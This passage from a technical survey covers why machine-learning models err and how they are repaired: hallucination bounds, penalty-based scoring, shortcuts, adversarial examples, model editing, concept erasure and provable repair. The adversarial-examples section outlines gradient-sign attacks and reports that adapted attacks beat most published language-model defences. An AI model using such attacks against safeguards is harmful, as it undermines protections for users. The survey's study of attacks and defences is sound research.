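The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the judge wrongly rejects strings that make up a tenth of the training text, and the model is calibrated, then about a tenth of the model's output also comes from strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

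The bound can be nearly tight, as an example with birthdays shows. A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

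Calibration is the crucial assumption. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the strings above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated, since the training text rarely consists of that sentence. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

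### Facts seen once

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many of these are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and eight of them belong to species recorded only once, then about 8% of future sightings will be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the text. Kalai and Vempala had already related hallucination to this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper added prompts and "I don't know" answers.

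The exact theorem is weaker for small datasets because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, the reduction is only half a percentage point.

The prediction fits some familiar cases. Texts mention most national capitals many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A revised version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also cites experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration. Invented book and article references fit less well. Titles tend to appear in many places, so few should appear only once, yet models have often made them up. The paper suggests that the network represents titles poorly. That may be right,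 but a theory is harder to refute if its proponents can cite another cause whenever the main one fails.

Critics have also questioned the definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits. The 2025 version separates valid strings from errors directly, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, but they should make models err more, so the assumption does little to weaken a lower bound on the error rate. The assumption that the model is calibrated is less secure after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning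 and much less so afterwards. The theorem therefore explains why a base model makes things up, but leaves open why a finished chatbot still does.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues blame the finished chatbot's wrong answers on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

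They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the prompt. If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, q, is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of −0.6, and one with a 90% chance has +0.6.

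The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is ahead. But if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini is ahead, with −4.8 points per 100 questions compared with −56.2 for o4-mini.

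The *Nature* paper also tested a simple repair on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives approximate percentages of all SimpleQA questions when the prompt contains no scoring rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with repair | Wrong, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
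| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The repair removed many errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the repair improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, and obscure trivia questions probably produce far more errors than ordinary use does.

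Adoption has been limited. The closest example the *Nature* paper cites is a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The score adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to fixing t at 0.5 for every question, however serious a mistake would be.

### Do models follow the rule?

The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but a model may not do it. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more often as t rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and found that they responded even less to penalties. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was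 100 points.

A rise in abstention can also be misleading. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the threshold.

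An inability to estimate their own confidence cannot fully explain why small models fail to follow the threshold t. Moon tested this by stating in the prompt the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with t. The average score was still 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the penalty formula as the reward, stating a random threshold t in each prompt. The trained model still ignored t, which they attributed to the noise of training on so many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each fixed penalty. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the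 model trained with the higher penalty declined about a third of the questions.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause of the failure. Wu and colleagues had trained with GRPO, which calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, and the division caused the problem. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. At t = 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. At t = 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, with a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The division cancels the larger penalty, so the model gets the same correction at either threshold. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and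 abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so the team also multiplied all the rewards at a given t by a factor that shrinks as t grows. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change the best decision. After these changes, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model stopped responding to t.

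Theory guided both the diagnosis and the repair in this case. The algebra identified the cause, the ablation could have refuted it, and the repair followed directly. But the repair is incomplete, because 81% is well short of the 90% target. On a version of SimpleQA, where the model knew only about 5% of the answers, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 38 percentage points below the target.

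Another approach trains the model to state its confidence and leaves the threshold to ordinary software. Wu and colleagues averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives only 0.4, so the reward favors stating the true chance. Their 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, yet on SimpleQA its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of much larger commercial models, although it answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

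### Shortcuts

An image classifier can give wrong answers because it learned a rule that works for most images but not all. In a test called Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can score well by relying mostly on the background, then misclassify a duck in a field.

A two-feature model shows why gradient training favours the background. The bird feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The background feature is +3 for water and −3 for land, because backgrounds fill most of the image and are easier to detect. With both weights at zero and logistic loss, each example pushes each weight by half the corresponding feature value, in the direction of the right class. The background matches the bird in 95% of examples, so the average push is 0.5 for the bird weight and 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35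 for the background weight.

After one step with a learning rate of 1, the classifier gives the right class a probability of 99% on typical images and 3% on the exceptions. The typical images now contribute almost no loss, so the size of the gradient on the bird weight drops from 0.5 to 0.06. Remi Tachet des Combes, Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in 2018. In the two-feature model, the bird feature would eventually dominate because only it fits every example. A large network can instead memorise the few exceptions, after which little gradient remains to reduce its reliance on the background.

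In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network often learns much about the birds, though the calculation might suggest otherwise. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from about 75% to about 93%. The hidden embedding already contained the bird feature, but the original last layer gave it too little weight. In the two-feature model, balancing the data reduces the initial push on the background weight to 0.5 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the new last layer learns from the birds.

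Gradient starvation explains why the shortcut dominates the output, but anyone who concluded from it that the whole network needed retraining would have been wrong. An experiment on the embeddings provided the evidence for a repair that needed less computation.

Later tests supported the finding but showed its limits. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues reported in 2022 that, once the last layer had been retrained, ordinary training produced embeddings about as good as those from methods designed to avoid shortcuts, and that architecture and pretraining mattered more. Phuong Quynh Le and colleagues applied the method to medical images in 2023 and found that the retrained classifiers could still rely on shortcuts. The standard method also needs images labelled by both background and class, so someone has to know about the shortcut first.

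### Adversarial examples

An attacker can make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these altered images, called adversarial examples, fool a network because small changes add up when the network is nearly linear.

A linear classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 numbers as input. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who may change each number by at most 0.007 can raise the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5, by giving each change the same sign as its weight. Reversing the signs of the changes lowers the logit by the same amount, which cuts a probability of 99% to 0.3%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the logit by only 0.03. The attack works because the combined effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the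 number of inputs, while that of random changes grows only with its square root. The rounding errors in flash attention were dangerous for the same reason.

In a real network the gradient gives the right sign for each change, so an attacker can compute the attack in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on the resulting examples as a defence. Networks trained this way often resisted one-step attacks but failed against attacks that took several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient each time. The linear account led to a fast attack and to the idea of adversarial training, but defenders who relied on it misjudged how strong the training attacks had to be. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used multi-step attacks in training, and their method became the standard defence.

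In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the label, even though tiny changes to an image can reverse them. To test this, they altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images reached about 63% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images with ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. It must therefore have learned something useful from the changes that people couldn't see.

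This account suggests removing the fragile patterns from the training data or discouraging the network from using them. It predicts that either repair will reduce accuracy, because the patterns are useful. The account does not cover every case, because in the same year Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images. The two accounts are compatible, since a fragile pattern may consist of many small values that add up.

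Neither has led to a complete repair. By 2024 the best defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, labelled about 94% of normal images correctly but only about 74% under a standard attack. Language models are harder to defend, because an attacker can write any text and does not have to keep the change small. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models. Almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

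### Claims that errors are inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and offers a proof that every language model must hallucinate. The proof lists all possible models and inputs, then defines the "correct" answer to input i as something other than what model i outputs, so every model is wrong at least once.

The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. The theorem would hold even if a model correctly answered every question anyone has ever asked, so it cannot explain why a model gets a birthday wrong. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof does not show this. It assigns input k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it guarantees only one failure per model. Assigning the inputs to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix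 the proof but not make it more relevant to actual questions.

They also use Alan Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. It follows that any model forced to answer such questions yes or no, without the option of "I don't know", will make infinitely many mistakes, though these can still be a tiny fraction of all cases. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the general claim. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

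An architectural limit can explain a real error if it applies to the task. Kalai and colleagues consider an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", the model uses only the words "out of" both times. It therefore assigns the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time on average, however long it trains.

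The opposite mistake is to conclude from a model's failure that its architecture cannot succeed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many errors found by testing models and describes the most general ones as usually intrinsic to the architecture. It also attributes weaknesses in reasoning about other people's beliefs partly to architecture. Yet it reports that GPT-3 largely failed standard tests of this ability, while the later GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of them. All of these models are transformers, so GPT-3's failures did not show a limit of transformers in general. The later models still failed when the tests changed slightly, which is a good reason to distrust their scores but does not establish an architectural limit either.

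Language models have often miscounted letters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, when the answer is 1. A common explanation is that models read tokens instead of letters, but *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) shows that this does not make counting impossible. A model could store the number of Ds in every token in its finite vocabulary, then add up the numbers for the tokens in a word. If the tokens are D, EEP, SEE and K, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

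Experiments are then needed to determine whether tokens cause the errors in a particular model. Boman proposes splitting the same word into different tokens, or adding a correct or corrupted spelling to the model's reasoning, and measuring how the error rate changes. If a different split reduces the errors, the model is sensitive to tokenisation, but other stages may also contribute to the errors. Boman has not yet reported results.

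## Can a trained network be repaired by changing its weights directly?

Retraining a large model to correct one wrong birthday would be too expensive. Model editing is an attempt to calculate a small change to one weight matrix that corrects the model's answer without changing its other answers. Related calculations can remove a concept from a model's hidden embeddings or make a classifier label a given list of images correctly.

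### A layer as a store of facts

Each non-attention layer of a transformer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the second matrix, W, as a store that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix when the model reads the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle". The value v = Wk is the output, which carries what the model has memorised about the subject. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they used gradient descent to find a value v* that produces this answer, then changed W so that it maps the Space Needle's key, k*, to v*.

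Many matrices would do this, so they chose the one that disturbs other facts least. If the columns of K are other keys and the columns of V their values, the new matrix Ŵ solves a least-squares problem with one exact constraint:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

Let r = v* − Wk* be the wanted change in output, and let C = KKᵀ. The solution is

Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The method is called rank-one model editing, or ROME, because the added matrix has rank one. Multiplying this matrix by k* gives r. Multiplying it by another key k gives r times (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so the edit changes the output for k more when k overlaps more with k*. The factor C⁻¹ reduces how much the directions shared by many keys contribute to this overlap.

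Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements, making one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training on the new statement also succeeded every time, but it lowered the score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

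### Protecting chosen facts exactly

ROME keeps the disturbance to other facts small. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead requires it to be zero for a protected set of keys.

Two dimensions are enough to derive their edit. Let W be the identity matrix, protect the key k₀ = (1, 0), and edit the key k* = (0.6, 0.8). The change Δ must satisfy Δk₀ = 0 and Δk* = r. The first condition makes the first column of Δ zero. Let P be the projection away from k₀, which sets the first entry of a vector to zero, so Pk* = (0, 0.8). Any matrix of the form c·r(Pk*)ᵀ leaves k₀ alone, and it changes the output for k* by c·r(k*ᵀPk*) = 0.64c·r. Setting c = 1/0.64 gives

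Δ = r(Pk*)ᵀ/(k*ᵀPk*) = r(0, 1.25).

Suppose the output for k* should be (0.8, 0.6), so r = (0.2, −0.2). The new matrix has rows (1, 0.25) and (0, 0.75). It sends k* to (0.8, 0.6) and still sends k₀ to (1, 0).

The edit requires a much larger weight change when k* is close to the protected key. For k* = (0.995, 0.1), the projection leaves only (0, 0.1), and k*ᵀPk* is 0.01. The update is now r(0, 10), which is ten times as large as r. With the same r as before, the new matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1). The output for k₀ is still unchanged, but an unprotected key such as (0, 1) now maps to (2, −1) instead of (0, 1).

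AlphaEdit's full formula adds a penalty on the size of the update, which for a single edit changes the denominator to 1 + k*ᵀPk*. This prevents the huge update, but in the example the edit achieves only 39% of the wanted change for the first key and 1% for the second. Longer keys reduce this shortfall but don't remove the trade-off.

In real models the protection is also approximate. Fang and colleagues estimated the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Hardly any direction was completely unused, so they treated directions with an eigenvalue of KKᵀ below 0.01 as free. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, 98.9% had succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once. But the score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so protecting the sampled keys did not fully protect what the model had stored about those subjects.

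*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROME and AlphaEdit are two extremes of one least-squares problem, which minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on new and old facts. Making the weight on new facts infinite gives ROME's exact edit, and making the weight on old facts infinite gives AlphaEdit's exact protection of old facts.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

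Meng and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer recalled the fact. They then restored the internal values at one layer and token, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Restoring the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, so editing the weights there seemed natural.

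In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where the trace is strongest, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

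They also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing then explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. They suggest this may be because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and editing does work better there. ROME's formula counts as theory-led, at least for single edits, because it was derived from the view of a layer as a linear store. Tracing would have misled anyone who used it to choose a layer for each fact. It plausibly shows where a model carries information, but this doesn't establish where a change will work.

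### Tests closer to ordinary use

High scores for single edits also depended on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers to questions, then asked it those questions in the normal way. The six editing methods they tested succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

Most of the gap came from two features of the older tests. The first was teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the second word wrong, the test still supplies "Conrad" before the model predicts the third. The second was cutting off the output at the length of the right answer. One edited model named Röntgen correctly and then kept repeating his name, a fault that the cut-off would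 have hidden. When Llama-3-8b generated text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate dropped from 95% to 48%.

Successive edits did far worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT gave the right answer to at most 0.2% of the edited questions. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new facts, scored between 23% and 53% on three models, but it ruined most of the models' unrelated answers, so none of these results counts as a repair.

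### Thousands of edits

Every edit adds a matrix to W, and Liu and colleagues analysed how fast the sum of these matrices can grow. As a one-dimensional illustration, suppose that every key is 1, every requested change is 1, and the original knowledge contributes 1 to the denominator of the update.

An editor that ignores earlier edits adds 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 each time, so after 10,000 edits the weight has moved by 5,000. An editor that also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, has a denominator that grows with every edit. It adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, for a total of about 8.8 after 10,000 edits. Solving for all 10,000 edits together changes the weight by 10,000/10,001, and this change stays below 1 however many edits there are. Liu and colleagues proved corresponding upper bounds for real weight matrices. The bound grows linearly for the first type of editor, grows logarithmically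 for the second and stays constant for the third.

They then derived an update that reaches the joint solution one edit at a time. It needs only a running sum of the matrices kkᵀ, not a record of every past edit, much as a regression line can be updated when new data arrive. On Qwen3-8B, the MEMIT version of this method had a success rate of 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The older methods collapsed in the order the bounds suggested.

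This repair of the collapse is guided by theory but incomplete. On the same dataset, the score for keeping the model's original answers to unrelated prompts was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The bounds also assume that the keys and the wanted changes stay limited in size, but both can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. The new update matches the joint solution exactly only if edits to one layer do not alter the keys and targets of the next.

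Other researchers had already connected collapse with growing weights. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) proposes rescaling each new value vector to the length typical of the original model, which delayed collapse more than fourfold on average. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the loss of general ability to damage in the directions with the largest singular values. Protecting those directions helped in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Some editors were stable before anyone had explained why. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that they share a normalisation step, and that removing it causes immediate collapse. The paper attributes the step's benefit to limiting the size of updates and reducing interference between them.

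Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently tested AlphaEdit's guarantee in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and confirmed the original success rates after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. After 5,000 edits, success on Llama3-8B had fallen from 99% to 49%. By 10,000 edits, the model had lost most of its MMLU score and had become worse at telling which requests to refuse. GPT-J's success rate also fell by half but then recovered to 98%, which Suresh and Hariharan could not explain. The edited models often generated incoherent text even when the success rate was high, though a fault in the released code may have contributed.

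AlphaEdit failed from the start on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2 violates an assumption in the derivation. The model normalises the output of the edited layer, so adding r to that output does not add r to what later layers receive.

### Training on the corrected facts

Most papers on model editing treat fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak results to how fine-tuning had been set up. Researchers had trained the model on one fact until it was memorised, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training, raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method on LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7% with no other change. Averaging the gradient over small batches of facts then reduced the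 damage to the model's general ability.

The full method trains a single matrix or layer. The table shows its results, in percentages, on LLaMA-3-8B after 3,000 edits. The model generated its answers without teacher forcing. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
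| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning took about 0.3 seconds per edit, compared with about 12 seconds for AlphaEdit. When fine-tuning was used to make 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion parameters, 99.8% of the edits succeeded and the model's general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. AlphaEdit did better on paraphrases in one other dataset, until Yang, Tang and colleagues gave fine-tuning the same extra training examples.

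Fine-tuning worked at nearly any layer, as Hase and colleagues also found. The choice of layer mattered more for paraphrases and general ability, and the researchers chose by trying 160 locations in LLaMA-3-8B. Training all the weights did badly, so it was still important to limit which weights changed. A developer also has to keep the earlier corrections and retrain on them when new ones arrive.

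Liu and colleagues published their update a year later. They counted an edit as successful if the intended answer had the highest probability, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, the evidence currently favors ordinary training for correcting many facts, and finding this out did not require a theory of how a layer stores facts.

### Removing a concept

Models sometimes use information they should ignore, such as a person's gender. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues derived a formula that removes a concept from hidden embeddings while changing them as little as possible on average.

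The main theorem concerns linear predictors, which multiply an embedding by a matrix and add a constant. Suppose a linear predictor is used to detect a concept, such as whether a text is about men or women. If the embeddings of the two groups have the same mean, the predictor's average output is the same for both. Under a convex loss, such as the usual cross-entropy, its average loss cannot be lower than if it gave that average output every time, so it does no better than a constant guess. The converse also holds, which makes equal means necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from beating a constant guess. The means are equal exactly when every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with the concept.

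For a concept with two classes, let σ be the vector of covariances between the embedding's entries and the concept, Σ the covariance matrix of the embedding, and μ its mean. If Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes

x′ = x − σ · σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

The two-feature Waterbirds model (±1 for the bird, ±3 for the background, matching in 95% of images) shows both what this achieves and what it leaves behind. With equal numbers of each background, the mean embedding is (0.9, 3) for images with water and (−0.9, −3) for images with land. To erase the background, the formula subtracts the relevant mean from each image. The second entry becomes 0 everywhere, and the first takes these values:

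| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird | −1.9 | −0.1 |

Both backgrounds now have a mean of 0, so the theorem applies. But guessing "water" whenever the first entry is positive is right 95% of the time. This is possible because the theorem covers convex losses, under which the few large errors cancel the benefit of the many small successes, and does not limit accuracy at a chosen threshold. A nonlinear classifier can identify the background perfectly from the four values.

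*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that small neural networks may still recover a concept after linear erasure. It also notes that a linear score can still be informative when the means are equal, if it is judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only linear predictors. They erase the concept at every layer of a deep network, arguing that networks seem to represent many features linearly.

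The example also shows that erasing a concept can weaken a useful signal correlated with it. The bird's signal in typical images has shrunk from 1 to 0.1. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports similar damage from an earlier least-squares method that erases objects or artistic styles. Such a method minimises the total error, but the error on an individual concept that should survive can still be large.

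LEACE's formula follows from the theorem, and applying it requires only means and covariances, not a new training run. But retraining the last layer is a more direct repair for the Waterbirds shortcut, because it doesn't weaken the bird's signal in the embedding.

### Repairs with a guarantee

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) calculate the smallest change to one layer that makes a classifier give the required outputs for a list of inputs. The obstacle is that a weight leading into a ReLU unit affects both the size of the unit's output and whether the unit is on or off for a given input. The network's output can therefore change nonlinearly with the weight, which makes finding an exact repair impractical even for small networks.

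Their solution is to run two copies of the network side by side. The first copy never changes and determines which units are on, and the second uses that on-off pattern to compute the output. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output for any fixed input is a linear function of the change. Finding the smallest change that meets the requirements is then a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently.

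In an example from the paper, a small network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The outputs should instead lie between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

The first requirement means a must be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second requires 1.5b + c to be at least 1.7. The largest single change is smallest when b = c = 0.68, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

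The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of segments of that line, so the method only has to impose the requirements at the ends of the segments. Computing the linear pieces becomes much harder in more dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could do this quickly for lines in large networks and for planes in medium-sized ones, but the full space of images has thousands of dimensions.

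Retraining on the original data plus the corrected examples may take days or weeks, and the original data may no longer exist. Fine-tuning on the corrected examples alone avoids both problems but can make the network perform worse on other inputs. If fine-tuning fails, the engineer cannot tell whether a repair is impossible or the learning rate was wrong. A linear programme for the weights of a single layer either finds the smallest change that corrects the examples or shows that no change to that layer will. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that, in their experiments, the repairs also helped with similar inputs and did not seriously worsen performance on others, but the guarantee covers only the specified inputs. Checking the network's behaviour elsewhere is a task for formal verification.

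Provable repair is guided by mathematical theory, but it does not diagnose the failure. The linear programme would correct the classifier's outputs for a list of misclassified images without showing why the classifier got them wrong.

Size is the main obstacle to repairing language models this way. Requiring one token to outrank all the others in Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 128,000 inequalities. A single matrix in the 8-billion-parameter version has about 59 million weights, so correcting one token could involve more than 7 trillion coefficients.

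Later methods removed some of the other restrictions. In 2022 Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li repaired ReLU networks by adding small patch networks that act only near the faulty inputs. In 2023 Zhe Tao, Thakur and colleagues developed a method that changes several layers, keeps the network's original architecture and guarantees the result for whole regions defined by their corner points. Listing the corners can be a problem, since a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them. Tao and Thakur's 2024 method uses linear bounds on the network's output instead.

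## Can faults be found from the weights and training data?

The repairs in the last section start from a list of wrong answers, but a developer may not know which answers are wrong. Someone who downloads a trained model may also have neither its training data nor a suitable test. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of faults in the weights, in the shape of the loss around them, and in the training data.

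### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed judging a network from its weight matrices alone. For a matrix W with N rows, they plot a histogram of the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W, divided by N.

If the entries of a large N × M weight matrix W were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N would lie between (1 − √(M/N))² and (1 + √(M/N))². With four times as many rows as columns, that range is 0.25 to 2.25. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) describes trained layers whose histograms instead have a long tail of large eigenvalues, with no clear boundary between signal and noise.

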